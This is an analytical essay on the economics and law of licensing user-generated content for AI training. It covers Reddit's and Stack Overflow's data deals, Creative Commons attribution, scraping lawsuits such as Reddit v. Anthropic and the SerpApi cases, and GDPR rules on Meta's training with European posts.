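Stack Overflow gives its contributors less power to withdraw what they wrote. The licence they grant the site is irrevocable, and the site can keep an answer online against its author's wishes because other programmers rely on it. Authors can ask the site to remove their names from their answers.

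### Reddit's prices

Reddit's data interface was free until 2023. That April, Reddit chief executive Steve Huffman told the *New York Times* that the company shouldn't give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. In July Reddit began charging heavy users of the interface $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Several popular phone apps shut down because of the price, which also set off large protests.

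Reddit's price per request was high for an app that made billions of requests, but copying the whole archive once would have cost only about $41,000. Reddit held about 17 billion posts and comments at the time, and one request can return up to 100 of them, so downloading everything would have taken about 170 million requests. AI developers couldn't buy the archive this way, because training a model required a separate agreement. Google agreed to pay far more than $41,000, which suggests that almost all of its fee is for permission and a continuing supply of data rather than delivery.

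Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Reddit announced the deal in February 2024, the day it filed to go public. In the filing, it reported licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. If Google's contract runs for three years, it accounts for about $180 million of the total, which would mean Reddit's licensing business began with one dominant customer. OpenAI signed in May 2024, for an estimated $70 million a year.

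The fees, as reported, are flat: Google pays the same whether its AI answers draw on Reddit a million times or a billion. By autumn 2025 Reddit wanted to change this. CJR, citing Bloomberg, reported that executives had floated "dynamic pricing", under which Reddit would earn more as its content became more vital to AI answers. They also wanted Google to encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums. They had some evidence on their side. The analytics company Profound found that Reddit was the site that Google's AI Overviews cited most between August 2024 and June 2025. (AI Overviews are the generated answers at the top of Google's search results.)

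Other companies already charge by use. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) gives the example of Pay Per Crawl, a service from the internet company Cloudflare that charges AI companies each time they fetch a page. If Google paid a tenth of a cent whenever an answer drew on Reddit, 60 billion such answers would add up to its present fee. Charging by use suits grounding, where the developer can count how often it retrieves a post, but not training. A developer may copy a post once and train on it for years, and nobody can reliably count how often the post influenced an answer. A usage-based contract would therefore probably still need a fixed fee for training.

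### The renewals of 2026

Reddit doesn't report its licensing revenue separately. It combines it with smaller items, such as paid memberships, under "other revenue", according to The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*. Other revenue was $39 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $43 million in the second. It reached $48 million in the third, up 35% on the year before, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. With about $36 million from the last quarter of 2025, the twelve-month total is about $166 million. The reported fees from Google and OpenAI total $130 million, which leaves at most about $36 million for Reddit's other licences. Advertising brought in almost 95% of Reddit's revenue in the third quarter.

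The January 2024 contracts are now close to expiring. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit was reconsidering its deal with Google, according to StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). Reddit complained that AI Overviews answer people's questions on the search page, so fewer of them click through to Reddit. Google is Reddit's customer and a major source of its readers, but it also competes for their attention.

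On the July call, the analyst Rich Greenfield asked whether Reddit might stop licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. Huffman answered that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that training, search links and AI Overviews were "all independent decisions". He also said more companies had become interested in the data, but he announced no new deals or renewals. The shares then fell 21%. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the fall to investors' disappointment over licensing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Greenfield had said on the call that worries about Reddit's American audience were already pushing the price down.

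In October Reddit warned that its number of daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if visits from search kept falling. Reddit needs new readers more than before, which weakens its bargaining position with Google, but Google also has less traffic it can threaten to withhold.

Reddit is also closing the routes that let developers avoid paying. It began blocking most automated crawlers in 2024. This autumn it announced that it would end its RSS feeds, which let people follow a forum without visiting the site, on November 13 because scrapers were using them on a large scale (quoted in Tsai, *Reddit to Remove RSS*, 2026). Public access to the data interface will end in March 2027. Existing licensing agreements will continue, according to the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Reddit also planned to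 test a mode that shows content only to logged-in users (Vargas, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, 2026).

These changes should make a licence more valuable, but part of the burden falls on volunteers. Reddit's unpaid moderators, who run its forums, have built tools on the same interface. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that 14,000 apps had registered ahead of the shutdown, and questioned whether Reddit's own developer platform could replace years of moderators' code.

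### What the fee comes to per person

Dividing Reddit's licensing income by its daily users gives a rough estimate of each user's equal share. The first two rows of the table use the $66.4 million minimum for 2024 and the user and post counts in Reddit's IPO filing. The last two rows multiply the second quarter's "other revenue" by four and use the counts Reddit gave on the July 2026 call.

| Yearly income | Divided by | Result |
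|---|---|---|
| $66.4 million (2024) | 73.1 million daily users | 91 cents per user |
| $66.4 million (2024) | 17 billion posts and comments | 0.39 cents per item |
| $172 million (2026) | 130 million daily users | $1.32 per user |
| $172 million (2026) | 26 billion posts and comments | 0.66 cents per item |

The 2026 figures somewhat overstate licensing revenue, because "other revenue" also includes income from other sources. Even using these figures, splitting the money equally would give each daily user little more than a dollar a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $6.18 per daily user, of which only about 33 cents came from other revenue.

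The results don't show what any particular post is worth. Many daily users only read, and many of the people who wrote the archive have left. A detailed account of repairing an old boiler may be more useful to a model than a thousand jokes, but the average gives every post the same price. Buyers may also be paying mostly for new material. Reddit's users added about a billion posts and comments in the second quarter. If the quarter's whole $43 million had been for those, the price would have been 4.3 cents each.

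The fee also depends on bargaining. Google could scrape Reddit without a deal, at some legal risk, and Reddit can sell access to the same post to several developers. If courts ruled that scraping for training was lawful, the price of posts might fall quickly, even though they would be just as useful for training.

### Stack Overflow's sale and its data business

Prosus, a Dutch investment group controlled by the South African company Naspers, bought Stack Overflow in 2021 for $1.8 billion. At the time, the site made money from advertising and from selling companies a private version of its software. ChatGPT appeared more than a year later, so Prosus can't have priced in today's market for training data.

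In February 2024 Stack Overflow launched OverflowAPI, a paid interface for AI developers, with Google as its first partner. Google planned to bring the site's answers into its Gemini assistant for cloud customers. OpenAI signed a similar deal that May and agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT. None of the companies disclosed a price, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for Stack Overflow as for Reddit.

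Data licensing is now one of Stack Overflow's three main products. The menu above its blog post *A look back before we look forward* (2026) lists Stack Data Licensing beside a knowledge base for businesses and an advertising service. It describes the data as "decades of verified, technical knowledge", which is fair for the archive, but new material is much scarcer. Programmers asked 1,304 questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

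In June 2026 the company opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI coding agents look up verified answers and add new ones. Each agent is tied to a person's account and reputation, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). If it works, Stack Overflow could have a new supply of answers to license, though AI agents would have written many of them.

### Whether a model can meet the Creative Commons licence

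Stack Overflow's answers are published under CC BY-SA ("attribution" and "share alike"), an open licence written by the nonprofit Creative Commons. Anyone may copy and adapt the answers, including for profit. People who share an answer must credit the author, link to the source and the licence, and indicate any changes. If they publish an adapted version, they must release it under the same licence or a compatible one. In 2009 Jeff Atwood, one of the site's founders, said he expected republishers to name Stack Overflow, link to the question, name every author and link to each author's profile.

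Suppose Priya posted an answer on Stack Overflow in 2019 with eight lines of code that merge overlapping calendar appointments. A developer may download her answer for training without crediting her, because the licence's conditions apply only when someone shares the material. A company that trains a model privately and lets the public use it through a website hasn't shared its copy of her answer.

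Publishing the model's weights is harder to judge. If the weights counted as an adaptation of Priya's answer, the developer would have to release the whole model under her licence, which it couldn't lawfully do if the model also adapted works under incompatible terms. Developers argue that weights are numbers in which nobody can read her code. This argument isn't conclusive, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. No court has settled the question for answers like hers.

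The clearest problem is crediting authors in the model's output. If the model writes its own code using Priya's method, nobody owes her credit, because copyright doesn't protect methods. If it reproduces her eight lines, and they are original enough for copyright, whoever passes them on should name her and link to her answer. But a model that writes from memory keeps no record of where a line came from, so when asked for a source it may name the wrong person or invent one.

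Grounding can solve much of the attribution problem. If the chatbot finds Priya's answer on the site before it replies, it can display her name and a link to the answer. A developer could also compare finished output with an index of Stack Overflow's answers and add a credit when they match, but this would miss answers the model had lightly reworded. A model that has only learned from the answers therefore can't reliably meet the attribution condition. OpenAI has promised to credit Stack Overflow, but naming only the site wouldn't meet the condition, because the licence requires credit to the author.

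Under Stack Overflow's terms, contributors license their content under CC BY-SA and also directly to the company, which may "commercially exploit" it. If the direct licence is independent of CC BY-SA, the company can sell access without following the conditions that bind everyone else. It is less clear whether the company can also exempt Google and OpenAI from those conditions, and the answer depends partly on contracts it hasn't published. AI developers can also argue, as GitHub has, that training is fair use and needs no licence.

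The open licence on users' posts, CC BY-SA, limits what Stack Overflow can sell. For years the company regularly published copies of all its public questions and answers for anyone to download. In 2024 it began requiring downloaders to confirm that they wouldn't use the files to train a large language model. Contributors objected that CC BY-SA forbids adding such restrictions. The company can answer that users also grant it a separate licence, but older copies remain available under CC BY-SA. It can therefore charge for a convenient, current feed, but it can't make the archive exclusive.

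### Who should get the money

The platforms have a reasonable claim to some of the licensing revenue because they hosted the posts for years, often at a loss. Reddit lost $90.8 million in 2023, the last year before the Google deal, and its investors paid for that. Contributors got a free service and readers they might not have found elsewhere, and most wrote without expecting payment. A platform can also make deletion a condition of a licensing contract, which individual users can't do.

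Hosting costs no longer justify Reddit keeping all the money it makes from licensing users' posts. Its cost of revenue, which includes hosting, was $70 million in the second quarter of 2026, while its net income was $253 million. Licensing adds little to those costs because Reddit already has to store the posts for its readers.

Moderation is an even weaker argument, because volunteers do much of the work. Reddit reported more than 60,000 daily active moderators in its share-offering documents. Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor estimated from activity logs that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. They valued this work at $3.4 million a year, based on American pay for similar jobs. Reddit's other revenue over the latest twelve months was nearly fifty times that. The comparison is loose, since the years differ and the researchers could count only part of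 the work. But removing spam and abuse is part of what makes the data worth buying, and Huffman promotes Reddit to investors for its "authentic human conversation".

The platforms' best argument for selling access themselves concerns the deletion of posts, but it only shows that someone has to negotiate on behalf of all users. In music, collecting societies such as ASCAP license songs for their members and pay them royalties. Reddit has backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard for charging AI developers that its founders modelled on those societies. The standard's members are publishers and platforms, so the money for Reddit posts would go to Reddit, not to the people who wrote them. When CJR reported on the standard in October 2025, no major AI company had agreed to honour it.

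Paying contributors would also create problems. Many Reddit accounts are anonymous or abandoned, and sending a one-dollar payment can cost more than the payment itself. Companies already flood some threads with AI-generated posts so that chatbots will mention their brands, and paying per post would give them another reason to do so.

A fund for moderators avoids some of this, because there are far fewer moderators than users and Reddit has a record of their work. A tenth of Reddit's other revenue for the latest year, shared among 60,000 moderators, would give each about $277 a year. But Reddit would have to decide who had done enough to qualify, and some moderators might not want to become more like staff.

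### Schemes that have paid contributors

Reddit has paid some users, but not out of its licensing fees. Under its Contributor Program, which began in September 2023, readers buy virtual "gold" to reward posts they like, and eligible authors receive up to $1 for each gold. The program rewards posts that entertain readers now, so the author of a useful answer from 2014 would probably earn nothing. In an earlier experiment, Reddit gave members of a few forums cryptocurrency tokens based on the votes they received. It ended the experiment in late 2023, saying it was hard to expand and faced regulatory obstacles.

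When Reddit went public in 2024, it set aside 8% of the shares on offer for a group that included moderators and active users. They could buy at the $34 offering price, and the shares closed their first day at $50.44. Only those with money to invest could gain, and they also risked a loss. Stack Overflow gives its contributors reputation points, which bring privileges on the site but no cash.

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, is the closest example of a company sharing licensing income with contributors. In 2022 it set up a fund for contributors whose images were in datasets it sold to AI developers, and it pays them according to how much of their work the datasets contain. The company earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. Shutterstock could set up these payments fairly easily because it already recorded who had made each picture and paid them royalties. Reddit would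 have to build such a system for people it often knows only by a username. It would also have to decide how to divide each payment between a post's author and the users who voted on it or kept the forum free of spam.

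## Lawsuits against firms that collect platform content without a deal

Reddit can charge Google and OpenAI for its users' posts only as long as other developers can't easily take them for free. Since 2025 it has sued several companies it accuses of doing so. It can't sue them for infringing copyright in the posts, because it holds only a non-exclusive licence, so it has to show that they violated some other right.

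### The rights a platform can sue on

Breach of contract is the obvious claim for Reddit to bring, because its user agreement bans commercial scraping. But a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, and crawlers collect pages without clicking to accept the terms. Courthouse News reported that Bright Data, a scraping company that X sued in 2023, argued that contract law enforces agreements, "not one-sided demands". Meta lost a similar case against Bright Data in January 2024, when a judge found that Meta's terms didn't stop people from scraping public pages while logged out. A platform has a better claim against a company that clearly knew the terms. In 2004 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Verio, which queried Register.com's database every day, and held that it couldn't keep taking the data while rejecting conditions it knew about.

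Platforms also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case servers. In 2000 a federal judge ordered the auction search site Bidder's Edge to stop sending eBay up to 100,000 automated requests a day. In 2003 California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. It ruled against Intel, which had sued a former employee for emailing thousands of its staff, because the emails hadn't damaged or slowed its computers. A large platform will usually struggle to show such harm, although a small one may not. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) describes how scrapers overwhelmed the University of North Carolina's library catalogue in December 2024 and locked out its users.

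Tortious interference means knowingly disrupting a contract between others. Reddit makes privacy promises to its users, so it can argue that a scraper made those promises harder to keep. Unfair competition law is broader, and in California it covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. X claimed fraud because Bright Data had disguised its crawlers as ordinary visitors. The judge didn't accept that this meaningfully deceived X, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*.

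The last candidate is a federal claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute that the programmers also used against GitHub. Section 1201 of the Act forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids selling tools for that purpose. Congress had pirated DVDs and software in mind. The section appeals to platforms because "any person injured" may sue, which could include a company that owns none of the works behind the lock.

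### When copyright law displaces state claims

The first four claims arise under state law. Congress wanted a single national copyright system, so Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, some state claims. Courts ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as text or photographs, and whether the state right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute. If both answers are yes, the claim fails. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

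Copyright law would override a state law that let any website sue people who copied its text. It would not block a lawsuit over a broken promise of secrecy, because the wrong is breaking the promise. A website's ban on scraping falls somewhere between the two, because the visitor makes a promise, but it is mostly a promise not to copy.

Genius, a website where volunteers transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics to catch the copying. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected the contract claim because it was in substance a copyright claim, and Genius didn't own the lyrics.

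William Alsup, the California judge who later ruled on Anthropic's use of books, dismissed X's case against Bright Data in May 2024. He found that the claims over scraping and selling data conflicted with federal copyright law. He wrote that X would be using contract and tort law to "entrench its own private copyright system", as quoted in The Hindu. He also warned of "information monopolies", according to the National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access*. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) notes that he left room for claims that protect a substantial interest outside copyright, such as privacy.

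Alsup later let X bring revised claims that scraping had impaired its servers, but X lost those too because it couldn't show actual damage. The other platforms that later sued had good reason to argue that they were defending their users' privacy.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on June 4, 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude without an agreement like those Google and OpenAI had signed, and that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit brought claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense), trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic disputes the claims.

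In July 2025 Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported that the company saw "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims. Only federal courts can hear copyright cases. If the dispute was really about copyright, Reddit would have been suing over works that mostly belonged to other people, and Anthropic could have argued fair use, which is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach-of-contract claims.

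Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic back to state court in an order entered on March 30, 2026. Anthropic largely won the first part of the test for whether federal copyright law displaces state claims, because she accepted that Reddit's posts are the kind of material copyright covers, but it lost the second part on every claim. She reasoned that the user agreement's restrictions on how visitors may use the site go beyond anything in the Copyright Act. She distinguished the trespass and unjust enrichment claims from copying because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed its technical safeguards. On the interference claim, she found that Reddit was defending its users' privacy rights, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains.

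Thompson decided only whether the case belonged in state or federal court, not whether Anthropic was liable. She wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that she was relying on what Reddit had alleged. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The procedure also favoured Reddit, because a company that moves a case to federal court must prove it belongs there, and judges resolve doubts in favour of the state court.

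Federal law generally bars appeals against this kind of order, so the case is now back in San Francisco. When Rijo wrote in late September, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits. It should still be able to raise displacement as a defence there. Reddit will have to prove what Anthropic's bots did and that Anthropic had agreed to the terms. Anthropic's statement that it had blocked its bots may help Reddit, since it suggests Anthropic knew Reddit objected.

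The trespass claim looks weaker. If the 100,000 visits were spread over the eleven months before the lawsuit, they come to about 300 a day, compared with up to 100,000 a day in the eBay case. Reddit serves more than 100 million people daily, so these visits would barely add to its traffic. Reddit would need evidence that the earlier collection for training was much heavier, or that the bots caused some other harm.

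### The lock on Google's search results

In October 2025 Reddit filed a second lawsuit, in New York, on a legal theory that avoids most of these problems. It sued SerpApi, a company of about 42 people that automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. It also sued two other scraping companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, and Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions from web pages. Reddit blocks scrapers from its own site, and it accused these companies of taking its posts from Google instead. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the scrapers opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

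Reddit also alleges that it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service was reproducing the contents within hours. If true, this is good evidence that Perplexity's answers drew on Google's results, though it doesn't show that the company trained a model on the post.

The barrier in this case is Google's SearchGuard, which runs small tests in a visitor's browser to tell people from bots. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that SerpApi's founder has described getting past it by "creating fake browsers" at many internet addresses, so that the requests seem to come from ordinary users.

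Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi go ahead on July 31, 2026. SerpApi had argued that Google's SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for the residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The comparison is a little generous to Reddit, because Google lets any person see the pages. But the test under the statute is whether a lock controls access, and SearchGuard does control bots' access.

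SearchGuard could count as a lock only if it was more than a request to stay out. In December 2025 another New York judge, Sidney Stein, ruled that OpenAI hadn't bypassed a lock by ignoring robots.txt on the publisher Ziff Davis's websites, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

Perplexity called Reddit's theory a "daisy chain" and said it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed the lock, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up and ran the searches through SerpApi's tool. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a scraper might therefore have a better defence.

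Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b), which covers tools that defeat limits on copying, because SearchGuard limits access. He also held that copyright law displaced the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims. Thompson had allowed both kinds of claim four months earlier, partly because Anthropic had allegedly bypassed technical safeguards. Engelmayer thought that bypassing safeguards did not make a claim different in kind from one about copying. The outcome of Reddit's state claims may therefore depend on which court hears them.

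The case is still at an early stage. In November Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose, which had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Why Google lost with a similar claim

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025 over the same lock. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on July 20, 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer ruled for Reddit, but allowed Google to refile part of it. Google did so in August, and she dismissed the new version on November 9. She did agree with Google on several points, including that SerpApi's alleged methods count as bypassing a lock.

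The two judges disagreed mainly over copyright owners' permission. Section 1201 protects a digital lock only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Otherwise a company could put a lock on other people's work and sue anyone who got past it.

| Question | Reddit's case in New York | Google's case in California |
|---|---|---|
| Did SerpApi bypass a lock? | Plausibly, through proxies and false browser details | Google's allegations are enough |
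| Did the lock guard copyrighted work? | Plausibly, since some Reddit excerpts run to several sentences | Not for ordinary results, but possibly for licensed images and text |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google | Google hasn't shown this, even with the Reddit licence |

In July Google had mostly asserted that it held licences, while Reddit described what its licences contained. Reddit could cite the rights its users grant it and a contract that limits how Google may use the posts and requires Google to protect them. Judge Engelmayer held that copyright owners who have broadly authorised measures to control access needn't approve each one. Reddit also owned some of the copyrights at stake, because it had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself.

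Better drafting explains only part of the difference. When Google refiled in August, it cited its Reddit licence, which bars it from letting third parties "extract and independently commercialize the licensed content". Gonzalez Rogers still found that the licence didn't show the owners had authorised SearchGuard. Two federal judges have thus reached different conclusions about the same business relationship, though they considered different allegations. Neither ruling binds the other court, and any appeals would go to different circuits.

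*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers gave Google until November 30 to file a third version of its complaint, or the case would end for good. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

By accepting Reddit's user agreement, users let the company sell access to their posts. Under Engelmayer's reasoning on authority, they may also have authorised access controls that keep everyone else out. Most users probably didn't consider either consequence. SerpApi's *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* argues that users own the posts and that Reddit is distorting its own policy to claim authority over them. SerpApi has an obvious interest in this argument, but many people post on Reddit because they want strangers to find their posts through Google.

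The possible damages are out of proportion to the harm. The minimum award is $200 for each act of bypassing an access control, and SerpApi calculated that Google's own count of its searches would produce damages of $7.06 trillion. By the same method, the three billion pages in Reddit's complaint would come to about $600 billion. The real number of acts may be much lower, because Google alleges that SerpApi solves SearchGuard's test once and shares the resulting pass among many machines. Even so, neither a company with a few million dollars in revenue nor most researchers could risk a trial on those terms.

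### Users' deletions and the open web

Reddit's best argument that these lawsuits protect its users concerns deleted posts. If a scraper's customer had stored Dana's post about a miscarriage in the database that its chatbot searches, the customer would not be notified when she deleted the post, and the chatbot could go on quoting her. Engelmayer found that bypassing Reddit's deletion feature could damage Reddit's reputation, because the feature lets people talk frankly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

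Critics answer that Reddit is restricting access to public speech it doesn't own. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, complains that attempts to put "a toll booth" on the open web shut out ordinary users as well as AI companies. Authors Alliance objects that the theory rewards whoever can afford the most sophisticated access controls, while a small library with only a robots.txt file gets no protection.

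Some organizations that scrape platforms also criticize them. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used scraped posts to report on hate speech on the platform, and lost in 2024. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, raised a related concern in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a case over software that browses websites for its users. It warned that Amazon's reading of computer crime laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

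Reddit's conduct suggests that deletion isn't its main concern. It could let anyone collect posts who promised to remove deleted ones, but it requires AI developers to sign an agreement, and it has sued partly for money. Engelmayer found it plausible that Reddit had lost profits because SerpApi's tool left Perplexity with no reason to buy a licence. Any damages would go to Reddit, which wouldn't have to share them with Dana.

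The lawsuits also do little for users whose wishes differ from Reddit's. Someone who wants to leave a post online but keep it out of AI training gains almost nothing, because Reddit's settings don't let users exclude a public post from its licensing deals. Another user may be happy for every chatbot to learn from their guide to repairing boilers, but if Reddit wins, developers without a contract will find the guide harder to collect.

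Reddit's treatment of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, shows how hard it is to separate the two motives. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the archive from saving most Reddit pages because AI companies had been scraping the saved copies. It also complained that the archive kept posts that users had removed. Both complaints were reasonable, but the block also stopped historians and journalists from consulting new copies of discussions that nobody had deleted.

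Reddit's rivals have also raised competition law in the dispute. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports allegations that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024, while Google kept it.

A court could protect Dana without giving Reddit control of everyone else's posts. It could order a scraper and its customers to check for deleted posts and remove them from their stored copies, and award damages only for harm that Reddit proved. Authors Alliance prefers a similar approach, which relies on contract and tort claims with evidence of actual harm. Reddit would still have to show that the scraper was bound by its terms or had damaged something, which would be difficult against a careful scraper that never logs in. Reddit would also lose much of its power to make developers pay.

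## Data protection law and the right to object

Reddit has cited its users' deletions in court, but those users weren't parties to its lawsuits. European data protection law gives people rights of their own against any company that uses data about them, including the platform they post on. A company can't take these rights away by changing its terms of service.

### Using old data for a new purpose

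The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person. This includes posts under a real name and often those under a pseudonym. A company that wants to use such data for a new purpose must show that this purpose is compatible with the original one and that it has a lawful ground.

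Compatibility is part of the principle of purpose limitation. A company may collect data only for specific, stated purposes, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To decide whether a new use is compatible, it considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and which safeguards it has added. If the purposes are incompatible, the company needs the person's consent or a law that allows the use.

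The GDPR lists six lawful grounds for processing personal data, of which only consent and legitimate interests are realistic for training a commercial chatbot. Consent has to be specific and freely given, and silence doesn't count, so an opt-out default can't produce it. A contract with users is another of the six grounds, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Meta's advertising, that it covers only processing that the service can't do without. Even if a court treats a click on the terms as a valid contract, as US courts often do, the company would still need another ground for training.

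To rely on legitimate interests, a company must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Fox Rothschild's *How legitimate is your interest when it comes to developing AI models* (2024) gives a conversational assistant and fraud detection as examples of legitimate aims.

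National regulators, acting through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), agreed in *Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2024) that legitimate interests can cover training if the company passes all three steps in the particular case. But they left each regulator to assess whether the old and new purposes are compatible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the Board opened for public comment in July, covers only data that a developer collects from elsewhere. Neither document therefore settles whether a platform may reuse its own members' old posts.

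### A public Facebook post from 2012

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lyon, wrote in a public Facebook post in 2012 that she had run her first half-marathon since her treatment for depression. She thanked her brother Paul, who had had a breakdown that spring. Meta now wants to train a language model on the post.

The link between the two purposes is weak, since Marta posted to tell people about her race, and a chatbot is a different product. Her mention of depression also makes the data sensitive. But one post among billions has very little effect on a model, and Meta can remove names and addresses before training. A regulator could reasonably find the two purposes either compatible or incompatible.

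Meta would easily pass the first step of the legitimate interests test, because building a chatbot is a lawful and concrete aim. Necessity is harder to show. The model would be just as good without Marta's post or any other single post, so a regulator has to look at the whole collection. It could ask whether Meta could manage with fewer posts, or with only the posts of people who had agreed. Other developers have built capable models without owning Facebook, which supports Meta's critics. Meta answers that it needs European posts for its models to work well for Europeans.

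The balance depends heavily on what Marta could have expected. In 2012 she knew that strangers could read her post, but she couldn't have foreseen a chatbot. She may not even have chosen to make the post public, because Facebook set new users' posts to public by default until 2014. This matters especially for her health data. The GDPR generally forbids the use of such data, with an exception for data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The Court of Justice requires a clear affirmative act for this exception, and Paul did nothing to make his breakdown public.

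Meta's best arguments are that anyone could already read the post, that the likely harm is small, and that Marta can object. The last argument holds only if she hears about the training in time and her objection takes effect before it starts. Without notice and a working way to object, Meta would probably fail the balancing test for a post this old and this personal.

### How Meta came to train on European posts

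In spring 2024 Meta told European users that it would start training AI on their public posts from June 26. Noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan on June 14 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead supervisor because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for a common position, a request that EDRi's *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025) traces to noyb's complaints about Meta, X and others. The EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 in December.

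On April 14, 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to train AI on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its chatbot, but not on private messages. It notified users in its apps or by email and gave them until May 27 to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission let the plan go ahead after Meta improved its notices, objection form and filters for personal details.

A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an injunction on May 12. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23, four days before the launch. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would have worked as well. They decided the balance in Meta's favour because the posts were already public, Meta removed details such as addresses and licence plates, and people had known of the plan since 2024 and could object. Mondaq's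 *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that the court ruled this way even though some posts would concern minors or sensitive matters.

The judges thought that people who post sensitive facts about themselves in public must know that anyone can find those facts. For someone like Paul, in their view, the ban on using sensitive data applies only once he asks Meta to remove the information. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they weren't entirely sure of this. Their doubt is justified, because Paul may never learn that Marta wrote about him, and the GDPR normally protects people's health data without their having to ask.

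The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court found no prohibited combination, because Meta wasn't matching one person's data across the two services.

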